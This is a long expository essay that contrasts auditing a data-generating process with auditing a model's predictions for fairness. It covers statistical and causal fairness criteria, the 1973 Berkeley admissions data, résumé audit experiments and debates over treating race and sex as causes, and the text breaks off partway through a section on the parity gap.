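# Auditing the Process or Auditing the Predictions: Two Targets of Fairness Assessment

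## Outcomes, predictions and decisions: what an audit can examine

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether statistical models, and the decisions people base on them, treat individuals and social groups fairly. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again before trial. A fairness audit assesses such a system against a standard of fairness. Much of the literature concerns which standard to use, but an auditor also has to choose whether to apply it to the real-world events and decisions a model learns from or to the model's output.

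Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, separate the two with the example of a music school. Each year a committee admits applicants to a violin programme on the strength of their personal information, education and playing. It also has records of what earlier committees decided. One can ask whether those earlier admissions were discriminatory. One can also grant, for the sake of argument, that they were not, and ask whether this year's committee assesses its applicants without bias. Tang and colleagues call the inquiry into the old admissions "fairness with respect to the data generating process", meaning the chain of causes, decisions and measurements that produces the records. They call the inquiry into this year's assessment "fairness with respect to the predicted outcome". (They add an inquiry into what admissions do to people's later careers,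 which matters once a model is in use.)

A process audit examines what happened to the school's earlier applicants, so it needs no model. Its result would be the same whether the school had bought no prediction software or ten rival products. A prediction audit always examines a particular model.

### The symbols

Suppose the school trains a model on its old records. The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic the audit uses to compare groups, in this case the applicant's sex. The features, X, are the other information on file, such as previous training and audition marks. The outcome or label, Y, is the recorded variable that the model learns to predict. For now, Y is 1 if an earlier committee admitted the applicant and 0 if it rejected them.

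The model computes a score, S, from A and X, or from X alone, which is its estimated probability that Y is 1. Its final output is the prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), which is often made by comparing S with a threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that a threshold of one half minimises the number of errors, and that the right threshold is higher if wrongly accepting someone is worse than wrongly refusing them. Ŷ therefore reflects a judgement that S does not, about how bad each kind of error is.

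The decision, D, is what the school then does. An applicant with a score of 0.62 gets Ŷ = 1 at a threshold of one half, but the committee may still turn her away because the programme has only twelve places. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, define the decision as a function of the score alone, which simplifies the mathematics. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) criticises the literature for too often assuming a fixed link between a prediction and its effect on people's lives. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) also treats bias detection, fair prediction and fair decision-making as separate tasks. In practice, an audit that finds no problem with Ŷ does not show what the committee does with it.

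### What Y records

When Y records a past admission decision, a process audit examines the conduct of whoever made that decision, and they can be held accountable if the audit finds discrimination. The same is true of the hiring example in the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), where Y is 1 if a firm hired the applicant.

The school could instead train its model on whether students graduated. Examiners influence who graduates, but no committee decides it the way one decides admissions. Graduation depends on talent and work, and also on whether a student could afford a decent violin or had to take an evening job. A process audit of graduation therefore examines those wider conditions, or how the school measures success, and any unfairness it finds may not be the fault of anyone at the school.

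Mitchell and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two meanings of "biased data", statistical bias and societal bias. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Courts, for instance, use re-arrest as a measure of crime, so a group that the police arrest more readily for the same conduct will look more criminal than it is. If a model is trained to predict re-arrest, this mismatch is label bias, a systematic gap between the recorded outcome and the quality it stands for that is larger in one group than in another. Features can contain similar errors. A lender may predict repayment from an applicant's past loans, and records that count only formal bank loans may understate how much people in some immigrant communities have repaid, because those communities historically borrowed more through informal channels. Data have societal bias when they accurately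 record an objectionable state of affairs. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even perfect measurements of crime would carry societal bias, since crime rates reflect, among other things, how a society defines crime.

A label Y that records an event, such as graduation, often depends on an earlier decision. The school has transcripts only for the students it admitted, and it cannot know whether the applicants it refused would have graduated. Likewise, a bank never sees whether a loan it declined to make would have been repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". An auditor who finds nothing wrong with how students come to graduate has therefore learned little about the people who never enrolled, and less about those who were discouraged from applying.

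### Three statistical criteria, and the one that fits Y

Prediction audits often use three statistical criteria. We can illustrate them with hypothetical records of 200 past applicants, in which committees admitted 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men.

*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

A model that recommends 50 of the women and 50 of the men satisfies it, but one that recommends 38 women and 52 men does not.

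*Equalized odds* requires that, among people with the same recorded outcome, predictions fall alike across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

The model that recommends 38 women and 52 men meets this criterion if it recommends 32 of the 40 admitted women and 48 of the 60 admitted men (80% each), along with 6 of the 60 refused women and 4 of the 40 refused men (10% each).

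*Calibration within groups* concerns the score. Among people who share a score, Y must equal 1 as often as the score states, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 20 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, and 0.3 to everyone else. It satisfies calibration if the committees admitted 80% of both the women and the men who scored 0.8 (16 women and 48 men), and 30% of both the women and the men who scored 0.3 (24 women and 12 men).

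With a cutoff of one half on this calibrated score, the model recommends 16 of the 40 admitted women (40%) and 48 of the 60 admitted men (80%), so it fails equalized odds badly. Mitchell and colleagues review theorems by Kleinberg and co-authors and by Chouldechova, which show that whenever Y = 1 is more common in one group than in another, calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold unless prediction is perfect.

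The theorems grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, the tool had labelled black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants labelled high-risk were re-arrested at about the same rate in both groups. Both sides were conducting prediction audits based on recorded re-arrests, and neither statistic helps explain why the recorded rates differ by race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* asks whether the data are accurate and, if they are, what caused the difference and whether the cause matters morally, which are questions for a process audit.

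Of the three criteria, only demographic parity carries over to Y in any useful way. Put Y where Ŷ stood and it becomes

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = b)

which is a claim about the school's history with no model in it. The invented file fails, 40% against 60%. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) writes the same quantity as a difference, under the name "total variation", and here it comes to 20 percentage points. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) has a general name, "data fairness", for criteria that depend on the distribution of the data alone.

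Equalized odds is trivially satisfied when the label Y replaces the model's prediction, because the probability that Y = 1, given that Y = 1, is 1 in every group no matter how the committees behaved. Calibration is also trivially satisfied if Y serves as its own score. Both criteria compare a model with its labels, so neither applies without a model. A model that copied the old admissions perfectly would satisfy both, however those admissions were decided.

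Parity in Y is a blunt instrument, however. An auditor can sharpen it by comparing like with like, for example only applicants with equal audition marks:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b)

This too needs only the data, but the result depends on what goes into X. *Classification* warns against conditioning on the mechanism by which a decision-maker discriminates. If the committees marked women's playing down, comparing men and women with equal marks will hide the bias. Equal raw rates don't rule out discrimination either. The same chapter imagines a company that selects carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, at the same rate. Similarly, a committee could admit 50 men after listening to every man's audition, and 50 women by drawing their names from a hat.

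### Causal graphs and interventions

An auditor needs a causal model to find out whether and how an applicant's sex affected admission. The usual tool is a causal graph, in which each variable is a point, each direct influence is an arrow, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. For the music school, the graph might be A → X → Y if sex (A) affects the training a child receives (X) and training affects admission (Y). It would also include a direct arrow A → Y if committees react to the applicant's sex itself. Two variables can also be correlated because a third causes both. For example, a higher family income can help a family afford both a specialist school and a better violin.

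An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, whatever would normally determine it, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Let X = 1 mean that an applicant attended a specialist school. Then P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is the admission rate among applicants who attended one, a comparatively rich group, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is the rate we would see if all applicants, rich and poor, had attended one. An auditor can also measure the effect of changing A along chosen causal paths only, which is called a *path-specific effect*. For example, changing the sex on the application form while keeping the training and the audition the same isolates the effect along the direct arrow A → Y.

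Predictions have causal graphs too. The arrows into the prediction Ŷ come from the model's inputs, while the arrows into the outcome Y represent its causes in the world, so the two graphs may differ. A causal graph doesn't determine which arrows are objectionable. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, treat that as an ethical question that data cannot answer.

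### Procedure, substance and the law

Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, and substantive fairness concerns who ends up with what. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces procedural fairness to social psychology, where Thibaut and Walker showed that people judge institutions partly by how fair their procedures seem. It also cites Rawls's notion of pure procedural justice as a source, under which a just outcome is whatever a just process yields.

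A process audit differs from an inquiry into procedural fairness. An auditor can ask both procedural and substantive questions about the old committees (did they listen from behind a screen, and did they admit as many women as men?), and can ask both kinds about a model. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) faults the standard criteria for checking what a model predicts while ignoring how it reaches its predictions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how that can go wrong when a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel, and the groups have equal rates. Ferrara's remedy is to train a second model to predict A from each feature's contribution to the first model's outputs. If the second model predicts A better than chance, the first model handles the groups differently. This inquiry is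 procedural, but it is still a prediction audit because it examines the inside of a model and not the origin of Y.

American anti-discrimination law makes a parallel distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, which Tang and colleagues trace to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a requirement which looks neutral falls harder on one group. Traag and Waltman discuss the best-known example of disparate impact, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high-school diploma that its business did not need, and race affected who had one. A music committee that marked women down would be engaging in disparate treatment. A committee that required an expensive summer course could cause disparate impact if fewer women had been able to attend.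 A model can do something analogous to either, by taking A as an input or by relying on the summer course. Both ideas fit less well when the label is graduation, because they presuppose a practice that belongs to an employer or school.

### Four pairs of verdicts

The results of a process audit and a prediction audit can each be fair or unfair, and all four combinations are possible. Traag and Waltman argue that the fairness of the outcome Y and the fairness of the prediction Ŷ are independent, and they give an example of each combination. They define either variable as unfair with respect to A if some causal path from A to it includes an unjustified link.

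An outcome and a prediction of it can both be fair even if the prediction violates demographic parity. Suppose gender affects people's taste for thrills, that taste affects who goes bungee jumping, and a model predicts bungee jumping from the taste. If no link in the chain is objectionable, neither the jumping nor the prediction is unfair. An auditor who insisted on parity would judge both unfair.

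A decision process and a model's predictions of its outcomes can both be unfair. If there is a racial bias in incomes, and income determines credit-card limits, then the limits are biased too, and so are the predictions of a model that estimates them from income.

An unfair process can coexist with fair predictions. In Traag and Waltman's example, a class bias affects schooling, and job prospects depend on schooling and work ethic. A model that predicts prospects from work ethic alone shows no class disparity, though the prospects themselves differ by class. This counts against the claim in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* that a violation in the data "propagates to any decision rule learned from that data". The paper's narrower claim, about any *accurate* model, is easier to defend, because the work-ethic model avoids the disparity by leaving out schooling, which would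 have improved its predictions.

The remaining combination is a fair process with unfair predictions. Suppose that gender affects arrogance in a way that wrongs nobody, and that organisations unjustifiably prefer arrogant people as leaders. A model that predicts arrogance from whether someone holds a leadership post will show a gender disparity that arises through the biased selection. The bias does not affect arrogance, which came before the selection. The same can happen at the music school. Suppose graduation depends only on hours of practice, and women and men practise equally. If the model estimates those hours from teachers' letters, and the teachers undersell their female pupils, it will underrate women even though the graduation process is fair to them.

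## Auditing the process with a causal model

The invented music school admitted 60% of the men who applied and 40% of the women. Its committees may have marked women down, or girls may have had fewer years of good teaching. An audit that measures only the raw gap needs no causal assumptions, but it cannot distinguish these two explanations, which call for different remedies. To tell them apart, an auditor has to specify which variables affect which, and the records alone will not confirm all of those assumptions.

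### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A *direct effect* of A on Y runs along the arrow A → Y, with no other variable in the diagram between them. Committees produce one when they give a woman a worse chance than a man with an identical file. An *indirect effect* runs through at least one intermediate variable, or mediator, as when sex affects the training a child gets and training affects admission. A *spurious effect* is the part of the association between A and Y that exists because something else influences both, so despite the name it is not an effect of A. Suppose the school compares its applicants by religion. Country of birth influences both applicants' religion and how near to a good teacher they grew up. Admission rates could therefore differ between religions even if religion had never affected anyone's playing or a committee's decision.

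A raw gap can mix all of these. Two universities could each admit 59% of men and 45% of women for different reasons. At the first, the science departments admit 80% of their applicants and the arts departments 10%, regardless of sex, but 70% of men apply to science and only 50% of women. At the second, every department admits 59% of its male applicants and 45% of its female ones. An auditor who has data only on sex and admission cannot tell the two universities apart. *Causal Fairness Analysis* makes the general point that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data. Recording each applicant's department would be enough to distinguish them here, but only because the example contains no other variables.

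Whether an effect counts as direct depends on how detailed the causal diagram is. If the name on the application form is added between the applicant's sex and the committee, the direct arrow becomes a path through the name. A reader commenting on a blog post by Jessica, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML …*, wonders whether one could keep adding mediators until no direct effect remained, and one probably could. An auditor therefore has to decide which variables are merely ways of noticing someone's sex and which are separate facts about them.

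### Four criteria for the recorded outcome

Researchers defined most causal fairness criteria for a model's prediction Ŷ. Tang and colleagues restate four of them for the outcome Y, because a causal graph based on knowledge of the world usually describes how Y arises. All four assume a causal model of the current reality.

*No direct discrimination* requires, for any two groups a and a′ and any outcome y:

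P(Y = y | do(A = a′ via A → Y)) − P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = 0

The second term is how often the outcome y would occur if everyone belonged to group a. The first is how often it would occur if everyone belonged to group a but the final decision were made as if they belonged to a′. At the music school, this means giving all applicants the training and audition marks they would have as women, but writing "male" on the form. The process fails if writing "male" instead of "female" changes the admission rate.

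*No indirect discrimination* has the same shape but uses other paths:

P(Y = y | do(A = a′ via π)) − P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = 0

Here π contains every causal path from A to Y that passes through a "redlining attribute", a feature whose use the auditor considers unjustified or possibly unjustified. The term comes from redlining, the American practice of refusing insurance and other services to whole neighbourhoods. At the music school, the expensive summer course might be such an attribute. The form again reads "female", but the auditor assumes that the women took the course as often as they would have if they were men. If more of them would then get in, the process fails the test.

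The result depends on a list of attributes that the auditor has to supply. Traag and Waltman instead judge whether each arrow in the causal model is justified. They call an unjustified direct effect a *bias*, and any causal effect with a bias along its path a *disparity*. On their account, *Griggs* involved a bias against people without diplomas, which produced a racial disparity in hiring but no racial bias in hiring. In redlining, if people of one race could not move into certain areas, the unjustified arrow runs from race to neighbourhood, and insurance is racially unfair even if insurers have good reason to use postcodes. An auditor working from a list of redlining attributes could miss this by considering only whether the insurer's use of postcodes was reasonable.

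*Counterfactual fairness* concerns individuals, or at least people with the same recorded features:

P(Y(A ← a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Y(A ← a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Y(A ← a′) is the outcome that the same person would have had as a member of group a′, including all the effects of that membership. Given what the auditor knows about a woman who applied, her chance of admission must be the same as if she had been a man. The comparison holds fixed the part of her that the model does not explain, such as talent or luck on the day, which Tang and colleagues write as U.

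The calculation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work underlies most causal diagrams in this field. Suppose that boys typically get eight years of lessons before applying and girls get six. The audition mark is 30, plus 5 for each year of lessons, plus or minus an amount that varies by applicant, and the committee admits anyone who scores at least 70. One woman has had seven years of lessons and scores 68, so the committee refuses her.

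The first step, *abduction*, is to infer what is particular to her. She had one more year of lessons than is typical for a girl, and scored 3 marks more than her lessons would predict. The second, *action*, is to set her sex to male. The third, *prediction*, is to run the equations again. As a man she would have had nine years of lessons and a mark of 30 + 45 + 3 = 78, and the committee would have admitted her. Her outcome was not counterfactually fair, even though the committee ignored her sex.

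*Path-specific counterfactual fairness* confines the change to a chosen set of paths π:

P(Y(A ← a′ via π, A ← a elsewhere) = y | O = o) − P(Y(A ← a) = y | O = o) = 0

O is whatever the auditor has observed about the person. It can include Y, so an audit can focus on applicants the committee refused. If π contains only the direct arrow, the woman in the example keeps her seven years and her 68 marks. The committee would refuse her as a man too, so the outcome is fair. If π also contains the path through lessons, the outcome is unfair. Several of the other criteria are special cases of this one. It becomes counterfactual fairness when π contains every path and O consists of A and X, and the criterion of no direct discrimination when π contains only the direct arrow and O is empty.

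To apply the two counterfactual criteria, an auditor needs the causal model's equations as well as its arrows. Tang and colleagues call full knowledge of the equations a rather strong assumption. Nobody can observe the same applicant as a woman and as a man, and another set of equations could fit the school's records equally well but give that applicant a different mark. The two criteria for whole populations require less knowledge, but they compare averages, so opposite effects in different parts of an institution can cancel out.

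### Berkeley, 1973

The standard example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women, a difference too large to explain by chance. Departments chose their own students, so the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues also looked at the departments separately in an analysis published in *Science* in 1975. These are the figures for the six largest departments.

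| Department | Women applied | Women admitted | Men applied | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 82% | 825 | 62% |
| B | 25 | 68% | 520 | 60% |
| C | 593 | 34% | 325 | 37% |
| D | 375 | 35% | 417 | 33% |
| E | 393 | 24% | 191 | 28% |
| F | 341 | 7% | 373 | 6% |

Together, these six departments admitted about 44% of the men and 30% of the women who applied. Yet women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the departments, and at a rate only three or four percentage points lower in the other two. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants.

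A causal model of these admissions has a direct arrow from sex to admission and an indirect path through choice of department. The table allows a rough estimate of each effect, provided that nothing unrecorded influences both where people apply and whether they get in. If the women had applied to the same departments but been admitted at each department's rate for men, their overall admission rate would have been 30.3%, the same as their actual rate. On this estimate, being a woman had no direct effect on the overall admission rate of the women who applied, and the whole gap between men and women came from choice of department.

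The estimate changes if one starts from the men. If men applied to the same departments but were admitted at each department's rate for women, their overall admission rate would rise from 44% to 51%. Most of the increase comes from department A, where many men applied and women were admitted at a much higher rate. The direct effect therefore favours women by seven or eight points among people who applied where the men did, and is zero among people who applied where the women did. The criterion of no direct discrimination, read literally, requires no effect in either direction, so these six departments violate it, at the expense of men.

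Bickel and his colleagues concluded that the committees had been fair on the whole, and that the gap arose earlier in life, when women's upbringing and education steered them into crowded and poorly funded fields. A reader who considers choice of department a fair route to admission can accept this conclusion, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* says that using department "might be deemed acceptable". But if department is treated as a redlining attribute, the same table shows a large violation of no indirect discrimination. Counterfactual fairness also fails, because it counts every path from sex to admission, fair or not.

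The records do not explain why so few women applied to department A. They may have been less interested in the subject. The department may also have had a reputation for treating women badly, or have advertised in a way that put them off, in which case the university would be partly responsible for the path even if no committee misjudged an application. The second half of the path can also be questioned, because someone decided how many places each department had, and the departments that women preferred had few places relative to the number of applicants.

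The proviso about unrecorded influences also applies, because the files contained no measure of how good the applicants were. If only exceptionally strong women applied to department A, their 82% admission rate might still have been too low. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reproduces a fuller diagram of the case from one of Pearl's books. It adds the applicants' career objectives and aptitude, and marks aptitude as unrecorded.

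### Changing the name on a résumé

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by intervening. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding names to fictitious résumés, which they sent in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

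Kline, Rose and Walters did the same on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination among Large US Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers and randomised the applicants' characteristics, including whether the name was distinctively Black or white. The applications went to about 10,000 jobs between 2019 and 2021, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*.

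This is a process audit by intervention. The outcome Y is whether the employer contacted the applicant. Names were assigned at random, so applications with Black names did not differ systematically from the others in schooling, experience or anything else. This closed the indirect and spurious routes, leaving only the direct effect of the name. Estimating this effect did not require a diagram of how race relates to education in America.

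A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation across firms of 1.9 points. A firm one standard deviation above the average had a gap of about 4 points, and a firm one below had almost none. In a working-paper version, Kline and his co-authors report that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5%, or about one company. WRAL TechWire reports that the car retailer AutoNation contacted presumed white applicants 43% more often, and that Genuine Parts, which sells car parts, did so 33% more often.

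The average gap between men's and women's names was not significant, but it too varied from firm to firm. So an audit of the whole labour market could have cleared employers of sex discrimination when an audit of particular firms would not have.

The experiment measured only the first contact, so it gives no information about interviews, job offers or pay. It isolated the direct effect by giving Black and white applicants equally good work histories, but real applicants' work histories may already reflect how earlier employers treated them.

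### How far upstream the process reaches

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) illustrates the problem with an invented clinic. A nurse records each patient's history, and a doctor reads the nurse's notes, interviews the patient briefly and decides whether to recommend screening for bowel cancer. Three economists study whether the recommendations discriminate by race.

One economist gives Black and white patients identical notes and scripts, and finds that the doctor recommends screening somewhat less often for the white patients. Another gives the patients identical histories to tell but lets the nurse write them up. White patients now get slightly more recommendations than Black patients, because nurses describe their histories as more serious. The last economist tests patients for cancer and compares those with the same result. White patients are much more likely to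 get a recommendation, largely because Black patients' families have seen doctors less, so Black patients less often know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer.

The three chose different answers to who counts as equally qualified for screening, and none of them has made a mistake. Bohren and colleagues call this choice the *reference qualification* and use it to define three quantities. *Direct discrimination* occurs when the decision-maker's rule treats two people with the same file differently because of their group. If r(g, s) is the decision on a member of group g with file s, direct discrimination occurs at s when r(Black, s) ≠ r(white, s). *Total discrimination* occurs when people of different groups with the same reference qualification face different chances of a given decision. *Systemic discrimination* is the difference between groups that remains among equally qualified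 people when the same rule applies to everyone, so it must come from their files.

In an invented example, a nurse rates the risk of 100 white and 100 Black patients with the same medical history. She rates 20 of the white patients low, 40 medium and 40 high, and 40 of the Black patients low, 30 medium and 30 high. The doctor screens white patients rated medium or high, but Black patients only if they are rated high. The doctor therefore screens 80 white patients and 30 Black patients, a total difference of 50 percentage points. Had the doctor applied the white patients' threshold to everyone, she would have screened 60 of the Black patients. So 30 of the 50 points are direct, because they come from the doctor's use of different thresholds, and 20 are systemic, because they come from the nurse's ratings. Had the doctor applied the Black patients' threshold to everyone, 40 points would be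 direct and 10 systemic. As at Berkeley, the size of the direct part depends on which group is used as the baseline.

To measure both parts with real decision-makers, Bohren and colleagues used an *iterated audit*, which carries the results of one round of discrimination into the next. They used an earlier study, in which employers had taken Black applicants forward less often than equally qualified white ones, to work out what entry-level experience each group would gain. They then wrote three sets of résumés. The first had white names and the experience white workers would have gained, the second had Black names and that same experience, and the third had Black names and the more limited experience Black workers would have gained. Each of 208 hiring managers saw four résumés and rated each applicant's chance of being hired from 1 to 10 (Imas, 2023, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit*).

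Résumés with Black names and less experience scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below those with white names. When experience was equal, résumés with Black and white names scored about the same, so nearly all of the total disparity was systemic. A conventional résumé experiment would have compared only the two sets with equal experience and found little disparity. The researchers had also told the managers how the differences in experience came about, but the managers still gave lower scores to the résumés with less experience.

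*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025), the published version, reports two field experiments. In one, racial discrimination built up over successive rounds of hiring, because employers discriminated more by race when workers were inexperienced and later valued experience highly. In the other, gender differences in the language of recommendation letters led to systemic discrimination in hiring for science and engineering jobs.

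The process can include other institutions as well as earlier events. In another experiment in the earlier version, participants chose how much effort to put into work that two companies paid them for. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort. Those who expected this worked less hard, so they also earned less from the other company, which did not directly discriminate. Girls who expect the music school to be biased might likewise practise less, and then do worse at every other school.

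An auditor can choose almost any reference qualification. If it is the file on the day of the decision, total discrimination equals direct discrimination and none of it is systemic. If it is a constant, everyone is treated as equally qualified and the whole raw gap counts as discrimination. Bohren and colleagues also describe intermediate choices, such as a worker's productivity in the current job or on entering the labour market. They argue that using productivity in the current job brings total discrimination into line with the legal idea of disparate impact, because it allows for differences that matter to the business.

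This makes the auditor's choice explicit but not easier. The formal definition of systemic discrimination counts any difference between groups that arises after the starting point, even one that came from taste, unless the researcher builds taste into the qualification. An auditor of Berkeley's admissions would face the dispute about choice of department again, because they would have to decide whether the process began when the application arrived or years earlier, when a girl first heard that engineering was not for her.

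(The word "systemic" causes some confusion here. Kline and colleagues have it in their title, but what their experiment measures is what Bohren and colleagues call direct discrimination.)

### The objection that sex and race are not switches

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject the idea behind all these calculations, that one can change a person's sex in a model and leave other things as they are. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism, which one could alter without disturbing the rest. Path-specific effects depend on this assumption. To find the direct effect of sex at Berkeley, one changes the applicant's sex as the committee sees it and either holds her choice of department fixed or lets it respond to her actual sex as before.

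They use religion to explain what is wrong with this. Someone might draw a diagram in which being Catholic causes a person to attend Sunday Mass and to believe in the resurrection, and then look for the direct effect of being Catholic on getting a job. But attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, or *constitutive* of it, rather than effects of it. Without them, it isn't clear what the remaining variable means. A modular diagram would imply that if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would still mean what it does now and have the same other effects.

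Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works in the same way. On their view, part of what sex is as a social category is that people regard mathematics as a male subject and that more men apply to study it. They support this with the case of an admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. She is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but she isn't discriminating in the sense that worries us about sex or race, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere in society. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics, we would see her conduct differently. So the wrongness of the direct effect depends on the same patterns that are supposed to be switched off in a modular model.

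Hu also illustrates the difficulty by asking, in a passage Jessica quotes, which Greg would be the white counterpart of Jamal. In Hu's example, Jamal is a Black high-school student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black school. Greg could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there if one adjusts for the school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. An employer's decision about Jamal might be fair or unfair depending on which Greg he is compared with.

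The usual reply is that a résumé experiment changes what the employer perceives, not anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan described their random names as a way to manipulate perceived race, and Bohren and colleagues say that such studies measure the effect of perceived group membership. A commenter under Jessica's post similarly argues that if a name is the only information an employer has, then for that employer the name is the race. The researcher can make this change by typing a different name, without having to imagine Jamal's life as a white man.

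This reply seems to me enough for the claim that a particular firm contacts fewer people with Black names. Altering one application doesn't change the social meaning of race, so it is harmless to assume that other mechanisms stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves grant that one can tell an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who doesn't go to Mass. Traag and Waltman add that social roles change over long periods but are fairly stable over short ones, and that one can identify causal effects within them.

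The reply leaves open what belongs to the signal and what belongs to "everything else". A name may suggest a neighbourhood or a social class as well as a race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from their names, but such evidence does not determine in general what counts as part of the signal. Another commenter on the same post imagines an employer who, with no racist intent, forbids afros and other voluminous hairstyles for people of any race. An auditor who holds hair constant finds no discrimination, while one who considers hair part of how race works finds plenty, and no experiment will show which of them is right.

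The reply also does not help with indirect effects. A woman's choice of department reflects two decades of her life, which a researcher cannot alter by changing a form. To apply the criterion of no indirect discrimination, and even more so counterfactual fairness, an auditor must still imagine a whole life lived as a member of another group. Traag and Waltman concede that they have no definitive answer about what should change along with the person, such as clothes, hair or jewellery, and conclude only that researchers should keep studying bias carefully. Even measuring a reaction to a name perfectly would not explain why it is worse than a reaction to earlobes.

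Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a category. These might help people argue about why a practice is wrong, but an auditor could not use them, as described, to estimate how often the practice occurs or to tell the worst of 108 employers from the best.

### Models of the actual world and of an ideal one

A causal diagram can represent the world as it is or as someone thinks it should be, and the diagram itself may not show which. Tang and colleagues distinguish three readings. In the first two, the diagram describes the actual world, and the auditor has either recovered it from data with an algorithm or drawn it from background knowledge about how the data arose. In the third, it shows the causal relations that would hold if there were no discrimination.

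A causal diagram of the actual world does not show which paths are unfair. Tang and colleagues use basketball as an example, where a player's sex affects height, height affects position on court, and position affects points scored. Most people would see nothing wrong with the path from sex through height to position. But if the same arrows are relabelled so that nationality affects favourite colour and favourite colour affects a record of reckless driving, the path may well look objectionable.

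A diagram of an ideal world cannot reveal discrimination in the actual one. Suppose the music school's rules forbid committees to consider sex, and an auditor therefore leaves out the arrow from sex to admission. The diagram then describes the rules rather than what the committees do. The direct effect calculated from it will be zero because the auditor assumed it was, and the auditor will attribute the whole gap to training or some other route. For this reason, all four criteria that Tang and colleagues restate for Y refer to the current reality. The auditor's beliefs about an ideal world belong in the choice of paths π or in the list of redlining attributes.

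The opposite mistake is to delete the arrow one objects to from a model of the actual world and treat the result as a model of a fair world. In the basketball example, someone who thinks height should not determine position cannot use the original model to work out how many points people would score if it didn't. The Berkeley figures show how far off the answer can be. If the women had spread their applications across the six departments as the men did, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, the women's overall rate would have been 51% instead of 30%. But about 570 women would then have applied to department A instead of 108, and it would have had to admit 82% of them. The six departments together would have needed about 380 more places. They would more likely have admitted a smaller share of all applicants, men included, and the 1973 figures are not enough to work out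 how much smaller.

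## Telling an unfair process from an unlucky sample

The Berkeley table covers every application to six departments in one year. Most auditors have only a sample, and a sample can show a gap by chance. Suppose an auditor of the music school has files for 40 men and 40 women, and the committees admitted 24 of the men and 16 of the women. The rates are 60% and 40%, as before, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. (Intervals computed this way contain the true value for 95% of samples.) These files are therefore compatible with committees that admit men and women equally often in the long run. With 100 files of each sex and the same admission rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 34 points, which is hard to reconcile with equal long-run rates.

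*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, by Joseph Rudoler, Alexander Asemota and Giles Hooker, extends this kind of reasoning to records with many features. They adopt Tang and colleagues' idea of auditing the data-generating process, but replace the causal criteria with data fairness, which depends only on the distribution of the recorded variables.

### The parity gap

Their main criterion starts from P(Y = 1 | X), the share of people with features X who have the outcome, counting both groups together. The parity gap compares the average of this probability in the two groups:

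E[P(Y = 1 | X) | A = 1] − E[P(Y = 1 | X) | A = 0]

Here E means an average, and A is 1 for men and 0 for women. The raw gap in admission rates has nearly the same form:

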